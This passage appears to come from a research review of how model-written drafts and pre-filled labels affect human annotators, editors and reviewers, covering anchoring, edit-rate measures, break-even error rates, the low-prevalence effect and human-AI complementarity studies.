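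Berzak and colleagues also had two students analyze the same 300 newspaper sentences from scratch, then had two others each review one of the results. Agreement on the full analysis of a word rose from 88.3% before review to 90.3% after. The reviewers had no shared draft to converge on, so the rise probably reflects corrected slips.

A pilot for *SciPaths* (2026), a dataset about the earlier work that scientific discoveries depend on, also avoided giving annotators a common draft. Annotators with help wrote their own answers before consulting a language model, and they did not all use the same model. Agreement was 69–78% on the main part of the task, about the same whether or not a pair had help.

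### When the model is the better annotator

Accepting a suggestion improves a label if the model is right more often than the person who accepts it. Where several people vote on each item, the model has to be more accurate than their majority. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. If everyone copies a model that is right 75% of the time, accuracy falls from 94% to 75% in the first group and rises from 68% to 75% in the second. Real annotators share some misunderstandings, so their majority is less accurate than this calculation suggests, and the case for the model is a little stronger.

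*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes a task where the model may have been the better judge. People trained by the US standards institute NIST decided whether a passage cited by a sentence in a machine-written answer supported that sentence fully, partly or not at all. They gave the same label as GPT-4o in 56% of cases on 22 topics where they worked from scratch, and in 72% on 14 other topics where they saw GPT-4o's label first. Some of the gap may be due to the different topics.

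The judges still differed from GPT-4o after seeing its labels. They chose "no support" for 35% of the pairs when labeling from scratch, compared with 18% for GPT-4o, and for 31% when they could see its label, compared with 19%. An independent judge carefully reassessed 537 sentence–passage pairs and agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original judges. In one comparison, kappa was 0.27 with GPT-4o and 0.07 with the human judge. Both figures are low, so GPT-4o's labels were not very reliable, but moving towards them may have improved the judges' labels a little.

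People often err by overlooking things, and a suggestion can help with that even if the model is no better overall. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset of texts that reveal something about their writer, an expert reviewed items on which people and a model had disagreed. The original human labels had a precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes, but recall was often around 0.5. Annotators had missed, for example, that a writer who said in Italian that a dish "doesn't look vegetarian" was probably vegetarian. Recall on the whole dataset must be higher, because the expert reviewed only contested items. The annotators labeled the texts before seeing the model's labels, so these figures show what they overlook without help, not how they respond to pre-filled labels.

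### Second passes over translation errors

The best evidence that existing labels can improve human work comes from *MQM Re-Annotation*, a Google study (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025). Professional translators marked errors in news translations, labeling each as major or minor and giving it a category. Later they revised a set of existing marks without knowing whether these were their own, a colleague's, or an automatic system's. Figures in the table are for Chinese–English and English–German.

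| Source of the existing marks | Share kept unchanged | New marks per 100 existing ones |
|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 81% and 83% | 30 and 41 |
| A colleague | 62% and 67% | 59 and 55 |
| An automatic system | 48% and 48% | 174 and 202 |

Translators changed the automatic marks most, which was appropriate because people had found 2.7 times as many errors on a first pass as the automatic systems had. About seven in ten of their final marks were new, so they clearly did not just accept the draft.

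To find out whether revision improved the marks, Riley and colleagues measured agreement between revisions that had no translator in common. Three translators marked each document, then one revised her own marks and the other two revised each other's. The researchers compared the self-revised marks with a revision by one of the other two, using an F1 score over the characters in the marked words, with half credit where two translators disagreed only on how serious the error was. Agreement rose from 0.31 on first passes to 0.36 after revision for Chinese–English, and from 0.32 to 0.39 for English–German. Since the two revisions had no shared source, agreement probably rose because both translators had found more of the real errors.

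Riley and colleagues then scored translators who had started from automatic marks against these human revisions, each made by a colleague. Those translators scored 0.38 for Chinese–English and 0.43 for English–German, compared with 0.33 and 0.37 for translators who started from scratch. They also took 12% and 2% less time, respectively. The gain in score was smaller in other comparisons, and one showed no gain. One of the two automatic systems had been trained on earlier professional error marks, so its drafts may lead translators to mark what professionals usually mark. That would raise the score even where the usual mark is wrong.

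To measure over-trust, Riley and colleagues also planted false marks in one document per language pair. Each labeled a word or two as a major error where none of three translators had found anything wrong. The researchers expected almost none of these marks to survive, but translators kept 13% unchanged for Chinese–English and 25% for English–German. The median translator kept about 9% and 14%, respectively, but one kept 79%. A few people who approve nearly everything can therefore account for much of the problem, and a team's average catch rate won't identify them.

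### Checkable answers and matters of judgement

Drafts seem to sway people least when the answer is written in the document. In *Digital Registrar*, Chow, Chang and colleagues (2026) had two pathologists turn 893 hospital reports on tumors and biopsies into structured records, with fields such as the type of operation and whether lymph nodes were involved. The pathologists started from a language model's entries and also labeled 196 of the reports without them. Kappa differed between the two versions by 0.015 on average, and the median difference was zero.

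The pathologists worked on the same reports in both versions, so they may have remembered some of their earlier answers, and they had also co-written the paper about the system. The average could be near zero because the draft helped on some fields and hurt on others. Still, the result fits the task, because a pathologist who doubts an entry can find the sentence in the report that settles it, and a senior colleague resolved the remaining disagreements. The researchers used the assisted labels as ground truth for the model, whose accuracy averaged 92% across organs. The small difference in kappa suggests that the drafts did little to inflate that figure.

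Annotators may disagree about whether a quote about vaccination shows a decision based on data because they interpret the theme differently, and rereading the quote does not settle that. Variation between annotators can be worth keeping on such items. If three of five people find a joke offensive, a developer could train a classifier to predict 60%, which describes how people reacted. If a suggested label leads all five to mark the joke offensive, the classifier learns to predict 100%, even though the annotators disagreed before they saw the model's answer.

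Many labeling tasks mix items where annotators make slips with items where their judgement differs. Having people revise their labels without a model, then checking how much disagreement is left, can show the mix. Revision should remove most slips, which a suggestion could also have helped with. The remaining disagreement is more likely to come from differences of judgement, where a suggestion would only favor one view. After Riley and colleagues' translators had revised the marks, the agreement scores of 0.36 and 0.39 were still far below 1. Part of the gap comes from where each person starts and ends a mark, but these were professionals who do this work regularly, and they still disagreed about much of what counts as an error.

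## How much of the model's draft survives in the edited text?

An annotator either keeps a pre-filled label or changes it, but she can alter dozens of words in a drafted answer and still keep most of it. Translation researchers measure the distance between the two texts with the human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER), which in its usual form is

HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) / words in the final text

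Each insertion, deletion or substitution changes one word. A shift moves a run of words elsewhere and counts as one edit, however long the run is. If an editor replaces 10 words of a drafted answer, deletes 8, adds 4 and moves 2 phrases, and the result has 200 words, there are 24 edits and the HTER is 24/200, or 0.12. Of the 200 final words, 186 come from the draft.

*A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) introduced the measure to score translation systems. The paper divided the number of edits by the average length of translations that other people had written independently, because dividing by the length of the editor's own version would let the editor lower the score by writing a longer one.

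Edited text also stays closer to the draft than those independent translations do. For 100 sentences translated from Arabic, turning the machine's draft into the closest of four independent translations took 49.6 edits per 100 words, while turning it into an editor's correction took only 33.5. Snover and colleagues had coached the editors to change as little as possible, so about a third of the distance to the independent translations came from people wording acceptable content differently. The editors also left some errors. Other annotators checked the corrected sentences without seeing the drafts and changed 0.63 words per sentence, mostly to fix small slips such as faulty verb agreement.

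### What the edit rate misses

HTER gives every word the same weight. If a physician adds "Please go to the emergency department today" to a reply, bringing it to 160 words, she has made seven edits, for an HTER of 0.04. Replacing seven adjectives in a reply of that length would give the same score.

HTER also doesn't measure the problems an editor leaves in the draft. For example, a draft might compare five treatments in a confusing order and omit a sixth. An editor could polish every paragraph and reach an HTER of 0.12 without reordering the treatments or adding the missing one. If she had written the text from scratch, she would have had to choose the treatments and their order herself.

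A higher HTER can reflect useful corrections, harmful changes or differences in taste. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compares translators with experts in natural language processing, who changed more of the machine's text. The experts repaired 255 of 353 faulty passages (72%), while the translators repaired 194 of 358 (54%). The experts also made 33 correct passages worse, compared with 26 for the translators, and replaced 99 correct passages with equally acceptable ones, compared with 49.

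A low HTER may only mean that the draft reads well. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors made substantially fewer edits to model-written scientific abstracts, mainly because of textual properties such as readability. However, authors with doctorates edited the model's abstracts more.

Edit counts are also an imperfect measure of effort. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Devatine and Abraham in which a measure based on text compression correlated with editing time at 0.81, compared with 0.59–0.68 for Levenshtein distance, which resembles HTER without the shifts. Comparing edit counts across languages is risky too, because *DivEMT* (2022) reports that translators make more edits on average in languages that are less related to English or have richer word forms.

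### Post-editese

Researchers compare post-edited texts with texts written without a draft to find out what editors leave unchanged. Toral (2019) did this in *Post-editese* for three collections of news and subtitles. Earlier studies had mostly counted errors and found post-edited translations at least as good as those made from scratch. Toral used four measures of the language itself. The table gives the range across six comparisons, relative to translations made from scratch.

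| Measure | Post-edited translations | Unedited machine translations |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 1.2–4.8% lower | 2.9–10.9% lower |
| Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as a share of all words | 0.5–4.3% lower | 0.7–5.1% lower |
| Difference in length from the source sentence | From 38.5% lower to 6.7% higher | 9.1–38.5% lower |
| Closeness to the grammar of the target language rather than the source | 2.0–13.8% lower | 3.1–33.7% lower |

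For the last measure, Toral replaced each word with its part of speech and tested whether the resulting sequences were more typical of the source or the target language.

The editors restored some of the variety. Where they had edited output from the same systems that Toral measured, they closed between 30% and 81% of the gap in vocabulary. Only one result went the other way, the length of English–French subtitles. Toral suggests that the people who translated these subtitles from scratch may have been volunteers, who tend to translate more literally than professionals.

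The comparison is less clean in two of the three collections because their editors were supposed to edit only lightly, which would keep more of the draft in any case. In one of the two, the translators working from scratch also started from a different language, Czech. In the third collection, Chinese news translated into English, professionals did both the full post-editing and the translation from scratch. Its post-edited texts had 4.8% less variety in vocabulary, and their sentence lengths differed from the source by 9.9% less. The other two differences were 0.5% and 3.3%. These effects are modest, but all are in the direction Toral predicted. They are not necessarily faults, since technical translation benefits from repeating the same term.

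All of this predates the use of large language models for translation. *BlAInded by Fluency* (Scourneau and De Faria Pires, 2026) describes later studies with conflicting results, sometimes within a single study. In one of the more recent ones, Schumacher (2025) found that students' post-edited texts had a less varied vocabulary and stayed closer to the structure of the source than texts translated from scratch, but the share of content words and the average sentence length did not differ significantly.

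Scourneau and De Faria Pires had GPT-5 translate a British newspaper editorial into French twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that asked for varied, natural French. Twelve translation students each edited one of the two drafts. The second draft had a 5.6% higher share of distinct words than the first, and after editing the difference was still 5.5%. Editing made the sentence structures more alike. On one measure of how far the structure departed from the English, the second draft scored 13% higher, but the edited versions differed by only 3%, which was not significant. In this small test, the prompt affected the variety of the vocabulary more than the students' editing did.

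The more natural draft was also harder to correct. It contained 24 errors and the plain draft 31, but students fully corrected only 15% of the errors in the natural draft, compared with 31% in the plain one. At those rates, an average edited text from either draft kept between 20 and 22 of the original errors, so the natural draft's advantage nearly disappeared. For example, GPT-5 had turned "European populations" into a smooth phrase meaning "public opinion", and three of the six students did not notice that "European" was missing. With six students per draft, chance differences in ability could explain part of the difference in correction rates.

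*Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in literature. Editing brought the models' translations closer to human ones in the amount and strength of their emotional vocabulary, but translations from scratch still had the most. GPT-3.5 drafts may have led translators to revise more heavily and recover more of the emotional high points than GPT-4 drafts did.

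### When the draft chooses the content

In translation, the source text largely fixes the content, but a model answering a question also selects what to mention. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) studied this with six radiation oncologists in Boston in *The effect of using a large language model*. GPT-4 wrote 100 scenarios, each with a question from a cancer patient, and an oncologist edited them for realism. Each physician first answered 26 messages as in normal practice, then edited GPT-4's replies until they were acceptable to send.

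The physicians' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. Two other physicians sorted the content into ten categories, such as instructions to come in urgently or advice on managing symptoms at home. The edited replies did not differ significantly in content from the drafts (p = 0.81), but they did from the replies that physicians had written themselves (p < 0.0001). The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the drafts and edited replies had the same content, but their similar lengths also suggest that the two were close.

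Some of the added content was useful. The drafts contained more patient education and more often included instructions for what to do if things changed, which a busy physician may leave out. But they less often included advice to come in or a description of what the physician would do next. Physicians who answered the same message without drafts agreed little on what to include (average kappa 0.10). With drafts, kappa was 0.52. Pre-filled labels raise agreement in the same way.

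The physicians judged that a draft posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%), and of death in one (0.6%). These are percentages of ratings rather than drafts, because 56 of the 100 drafts had two raters. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the case was or what the patient should do, so the drafts were weakest on content that physicians included more often when they wrote alone.

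In daily practice, physicians seem to keep less of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that they seldom used drafts in live pilots and almost always edited those they did use. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a live study of 10,679 replies in which access to drafts made replies longer. Physicians in that study kept the pleasantries and made substantive edits to the rest. In one example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a draft of 103 words became a reply of 59. These physicians knew their patients and could ignore the draft. Paid annotators who have to start from a draft are more like Chen and colleagues' physicians.

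### What professional writers notice

For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired 18 professional writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative nonfiction by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The writers made 8,035 edits, about 7.6 per paragraph. Their objections were consistent enough to sort into seven categories, including clichés and unnecessary exposition. No model wrote better than the others. Experts generally preferred the writers' edits to edits by a language model, and preferred both to the unedited paragraphs.

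An illustration in the paper shows that such edits can greatly improve a text without changing its structure. In a draft about a regular dinner at a Japanese restaurant, the editor replaces a line about humming conversation and clinking chopsticks with "we have our father-daughter dinner" and adds that the two have come for two years, since the narrator's mother died. The reader now learns why the dinner matters, but the paragraph still opens on "every other Thursday" and moves on to the chef's nod. Another response to the same instruction starts with the narrator parking the car and finding the restaurant quiet at noon on a weekday.

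Chakrabarty and colleagues defined an edit as a change to phrases, clauses or sentences, so their data can't show whether the writers wanted to restructure the paragraph. A reward model trained on edits, like the one in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, can therefore learn to avoid clichés but has little chance to learn a different way of opening a scene.

Expert edits don't reliably remove the signs of a model's writing. *MixDetect* (2026) describes a detector that scores how much AI editing a text contains. After experts edited a collection of model answers, the score fell in 66.5% or 70.4% of cases, depending on the version of the detector. Larger edits tended to lower it more. The detector makes mistakes, so an edit may have removed some signs of the model's writing even when the score didn't fall.

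### Texts that resemble one another

If editors keep the model's habits, texts by different people should become more alike. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, tested this on writing in which people want to sound like themselves, such as wedding vows or an apology. The 81 participants wrote alone in one half of the experiment, and in the other they listed details, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini, and edited it to match their own style. The researchers measured stylistic similarity with a model trained to recognize authors, and expressed differences in standard deviations.

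Editing moved the texts 0.55 standard deviations closer to the writer's unassisted style, and they came to resemble that writer's style more than other participants'. Some of the most effective changes were small and personal, such as replacing "cozy" with "comfortable" or switching to British spelling. But the edited texts were still much closer to the model's style than to the writer's own (a gap of 1.43), and edited texts by different people were 1.42 standard deviations more alike than texts they had written alone.

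The participants rated their edited texts as sounding as much like themselves as the texts they had written unaided (a difference of 0.01). They may have overlooked the model's writing habits or considered them irrelevant to their own style. Either way, asking the editors won't tell a developer how much of a draft's style remains.

The measure probably exaggerates how far the edited text is from the writer's own style, because participants did different tasks with and without a draft. A person's wedding vows and apology letter may sound different even if she writes both without a draft. But the experiment may understate how similar edited texts would be in a labeling project, because annotators who correct the same answer start from identical words, while each participant had a separate draft containing her own details.

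### Training on text near the model's own output

Edited texts used as training data stay close to what the model would have written anyway. Suppose half of the people who answer a medical question unaided would mention the cost of a treatment, but the model mentions it in only 10% of its drafts. If editors never delete the point and add it to 5% of the drafts that lack it, it appears in 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 14.5% of the edited answers.

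Supervised fine-tuning on these answers teaches the model to mention cost about 14.5% of the time, compared with 50% if people had written the answers without drafts. Preference pairs of drafts and their edits don't fill the gap, because a pair can't teach the model about a topic missing from both. If the next model mentioned cost in exactly 14.5% of its answers and wrote the next round of drafts, the same editing habits would raise the share of edited answers that mention cost to 18.8%. It would take twelve rounds to pass 50%.

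These rates are invented, and none of the experiments in this section trained a model on the edited texts, so the effect on a model's answers is an inference. Narrow data does little harm when a question has one right answer or when the developer wants uniform terminology. It does more harm when the developer is paying people for what the model lacks, such as a physician's sense of urgency or a novelist's choice of where to begin.

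She would not notice the gap from HTER. Raising the share of answers that mention cost from 14.5% to half might add a ten-word sentence to about a third of the answers, which for 200-word answers raises the average HTER by less than 0.02. To see the gap, she would have to collect some unaided answers to the same prompts and count how often each topic appears in both sets.

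## Can people still improve drafts as good as their own work?

People can improve a draft that is as good as their own work because they don't always make the same mistakes as the model. But as drafts get better, reviewers have fewer errors to fix and more correct work that they might make worse. In experiments, people working with a model usually do better than people working alone, but worse than the person or the model alone, whichever is better.

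### The break-even error rate

If accuracy is all that matters, review is worthwhile only when the reviewer repairs more items than she spoils, that is, when ec is greater than (1 − e)s. Solving for e gives the draft error rate above which review helps:

e > s / (c + s)

Suppose 2% of the drafts are wrong, and the reviewer corrects 30% of the wrong ones and introduces errors into 2% of the correct ones. In 1,000 drafts, she fixes 6 of the 20 errors and adds about 20 new ones. That leaves about 34 errors, or 3.4%, so the dataset would have been better without her review. She would need to correct 98% of the wrong drafts to offset the errors she introduces.

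| Catch rate | Spoil rate | Review helps if the draft error rate is above | Error after review if 2% of drafts are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 6.3% | 3.4% |
| 60% | 2% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 60% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.3% |

When drafts are this good, cutting the spoil rate to a quarter improves the result more than doubling the catch rate. A reviewer who changes only what she can show to be wrong is more useful than one who searches harder but also rewrites things she merely dislikes.

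Reviewers can realistically catch 30% of the errors in a draft. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the false statements, and a similar share of the omissions.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked a model's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. If they had corrected every wrong rating they disagreed with and changed every correct one they disagreed with to a wrong one, their review would have reduced the number of errors only if more than about 19% of the model's ratings were wrong. The real threshold is probably lower, because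 an expert who doubts a rating may look again and leave it alone.

### People, models and the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples.

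| People and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

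In decision tasks, people choose from a fixed set of options, as annotators do when they correct pre-filled labels. In creation tasks, they produce open-ended content, which is closer to editing a response. The difference in gain between the two is statistically significant, but the gain for creation tasks is estimated from only 34 results and could be zero. So the case for editing responses looks better than the case for correcting labels, but it isn't strong.

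The result depended most on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotted fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%. The researchers hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong places.

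Drafts as good as the reviewer's own work fall between the last two rows of the table. The effect is probably small, and should be positive or negative depending on whether the reviewer and the model make different mistakes.

Comparing post-editing with the better of the model alone and people alone also sets a higher bar than developers face in practice. Researchers know which one did better because they measured both, and when the two are close, chance partly decides which one looks better. A developer starting on a new kind of item may not know whether her model beats her annotators, so human review also protects her against guessing wrong.

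Most of the AI systems in those experiments were not generative, so *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract their results. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also include the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). The extraction may contain mistakes, since the human checks covered only 30 papers at each step, but the pattern matches that of the earlier analysis, which covered almost entirely different experiments.

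Human-AI combinations in *AutoAnalysis* did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, but it may point to a weakness of post-editing, where the person goes over an item the model has already finished.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* argues that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because participants rarely had a chance to learn. Its reanalysis of the 74 papers behind that result found that human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when participants also got this feedback and with losses when they didn't. Annotators who never learn whether their corrections were right are in the same position as most participants in the 74 papers.

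### Why reviewers miss rare errors

The break-even formula treats the catch rate as fixed, but the catch rate probably falls as drafts improve and errors become rarer. In visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in an X-rayed bag, people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the first experiment on it, by Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

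Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancers made up about 1% of what the radiologists saw, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 images in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed the first time. The radiologists knew the second session was an experiment, so the two settings differed in more than the share of cancers. The researchers think motivation is unlikely to explain the gap, because the radiologists believed the first images came from real patients.

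Researchers usually explain the low-prevalence effect with two thresholds, which Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. One is how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target, and the other is how long they search before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence, while their ability to tell targets from other things stays about the same. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most misses to drifting attention.

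People who demand more evidence also raise fewer false alarms. The radiologists flagged 20% of the healthy cases in normal work and 27% in the later session, though the difference was not significant. If their detection and false alarm rates were a reviewer's catch and spoil rates, the break-even error rate would be about 22% in normal work and 23% in the session. So the effect doesn't necessarily make useful review harmful. The reviewer fixes fewer errors but also spoils fewer correct items, and Evans and colleagues consider such caution sensible in most situations. It becomes a problem when a missed error does much more harm than a needless correction, as with cancer.

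People behave similarly when they check a model's output. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants looked for target letters in images on which a simulated model had drawn boxes. When the model was more accurate, participants were faster and more accurate overall, but they more often accepted a box around the wrong letter. Participants who noticed that a model was poor searched the images thoroughly. The translation annotators in Zouhar and colleagues' experiment accepted fewer of GPT-4's marks after it had missed an obviously garbled sentence.

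AI reviewers may also need to be told how often drafts contain errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-written financial briefs against company accounts. When the researchers told it the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. The test covered only one model and gives no direct evidence about people.

None of this research tested whether reviewers find factual mistakes in long answers, and a text gives a reviewer more clues than a field of letters does. But planted-error tests probably overstate the share of errors that reviewers would catch in a strong model's drafts. In *EduPanel*, about a quarter of the ratings that experts checked contained a planted error, far more than the 2% in the invented case.

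### More reviewers and more practice

Developers often deal with missed errors by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, show how this can fail when the thing to find is rare. Students labeled images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When they knew that only 10% of the cells were cancerous, they missed 51.1% of those on average. A majority of seven students missed even more, because voting amplifies whatever most people do. If each person is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability

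p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half.

For the reviewer in the invented case, who catches 30% of errors, the formula gives a catch rate of only about 22% for a majority of three such reviewers. But voting also prevents most of the damage, since two people rarely spoil the same correct label. The spoil rate falls from 2% to about 0.12%, and the error rate after review is 1.7%, compared with 3.4% for one reviewer. Three people's work would therefore reduce the errors in 1,000 labels from 20 to about 17. Even this assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently, which people who see the same draft often don't.

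Feedback may help reviewers learn when to trust a model, as the reanalysis of Vaccaro and colleagues' papers suggests. But when nearly every draft is right, feedback mostly confirms that approving was correct. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only when participants got feedback. Without feedback, people who sort items into categories sometimes do the opposite and widen the rare category to include milder cases. A reviewer who has seen no serious errors for an hour might similarly start to "correct" harmless wording, which would raise the spoil rate when there is little to repair. This is an inference, because the widening appeared in sorting tasks but not reliably in search tasks.

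Changing what people expect to see seems to help them find rare targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a T among Ls in images, only 10% of which contained one. Adding 50 images with feedback, either all with a T or half with one, helped the students find more of the rare Ts in the other images without more false alarms. Other remedies had failed in earlier work, such as making people wait before they answered or showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit was larger for the kind that the extra images showed more often. A developer who plants garbled sentences among the drafts may therefore make reviewers better at finding garbled sentences but not wrong dates.

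Epping and colleagues got a similar result on a commercial labeling platform, where 20% of the images to be labeled showed cancerous cells. Annotators missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice images with known answers showed them than when 20% did.

The errors that remain in better drafts may also be harder to see. Scourneau and De Faria Pires's students corrected a smaller share of the errors in the more natural translation than in the plainer one. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, expect supervision to get harder as a system's abilities exceed its overseer's by more. For sufficiently powerful systems, they plan to use AI to help with oversight.

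### What an average hides

A model can match a person on average and still be much worse on some items. Suppose 900 of 1,000 medical questions are routine and 100 depend on how the local hospital works. The model gets 97% of the routine questions and 50% of the local ones right, while a physician gets 93% and 85% right. Both get about 92% right overall. If the physician's answers replaced the model's on the local questions only, the total would be almost 96%. She would have to know which questions to correct, which is why some developers send only uncertain items to people.

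In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 patients' questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing a draft by GPT-4o, and telling the model what to change. Other surgeons in the group rated the answers without knowing how they had been produced. Both ways of using drafts scored higher than writing from scratch for accuracy, completeness and safety. However, the answers written from scratch averaged only 90 characters, compared with 335 for the edited ones, and some gave the patient little information.

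The study had no condition with unedited drafts, so it can't show whether the surgeons improved them. They changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit directly. But some of the changes they made, either directly or by giving instructions, clearly mattered. One draft told patients not to eat for six hours before surgery, and a surgeon pointed out that the usual local anesthetic requires only two hours of fasting and allows a light breakfast. Another draft wrongly said that no needle goes into the eye. Surgeons also made many answers shorter and more definite, because patients want a direct answer to questions such as whether they can swim.

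A grader who scores completeness would mark such cuts down. The best argument for expert editors is that they may be improving something benchmarks don't measure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits for people working with AI, but researchers usually measured performance on a single task over a short time and rarely measured what happened to patients. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, raters often judged AI-written replies as good as clinicians' own or better, yet in live pilots clinicians edited nearly all the drafts they used. The clinicians may have been adding what they knew about the patient, as in the clinical notes Jeong and colleagues examined, or writing the way they preferred.

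Experts' knowledge doesn't improve a draft when they approve advice they wouldn't have given themselves. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left the draft's advice of one week unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". In an edit log, approvals like his look the same as agreement.

Evidence from scientific writing is less encouraging. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), people made an average of 300 individual edits to an abstract without improving its final quality on the paper's measures. Editing made AI-written abstracts more concise, but they still differed from human-written ones in the same ways as before. Editors improved the weaker passages, mostly by replacing text, and improved the passages that were already good less. This fits the break-even condition if each passage is treated as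 an item, since editing helps where there is enough to fix.

Fiction may be different, because experts in an experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues preferred model-written paragraphs after professional writers had edited them. The models were from 2024, and stronger ones might leave writers less to fix. OpenAI's contractors improved CriticGPT's critiques of code mainly by deleting false claims.

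Counting errors also treats them as equally costly. If missing an error is k times as bad as spoiling a correct draft, review helps when

k × ec > (1 − e)s

In the invented case with 2% errors, k has to be greater than about 3.3. A physician who fixes 6 dangerous instructions in 1,000 replies and makes 20 others slightly clumsier has done useful work, even though more replies are now flawed. But a labeler who corrects 6 wrong topic tags and spoils 20 right ones has made the labels less accurate overall.

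Experts also lose some of their advantages over the model once somebody writes down what they know. A hospital that puts its fasting rule into the model's instructions no longer needs a surgeon to correct it in every draft. Other knowledge is harder to pass on. One surgeon in Sharma and colleagues' study said he would answer a question about swimming differently for a rural patient who swims in a well than for a city patient who uses a pool, and the model can't do that without information about the patient.

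## What reduces anchoring while keeping the help?

Developers can reduce anchoring and keep some of the help by showing annotators the evidence a model has found and hiding its verdict. They can also ask people only about items where the model has low confidence, since people are most likely to do better than the model on those. Google DeepMind tested both measures in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Asking only about low-confidence items still worked once the raters had gained experience, but showing evidence without the verdict did not.

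### Sending the doubtful items to people

The DeepMind researchers collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct. They also fine-tuned a Gemini model to check facts. The model splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict on the whole sentence.

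The researchers ran this model 50 times on every sentence, discarded the runs with formatting errors and took the most common verdict. They used the share of remaining runs that gave this verdict as the model's confidence. If 20 of 33 remaining runs rated a sentence accurate, for instance, the verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence. The model was right more often when more of its runs agreed.

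The model's verdict was right for 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 raters came from Prolific, and the researchers had not selected them for fact-checking skill. They were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote (84.7% according to the paper's appendix), so the model would have been the better choice to do the whole job alone.

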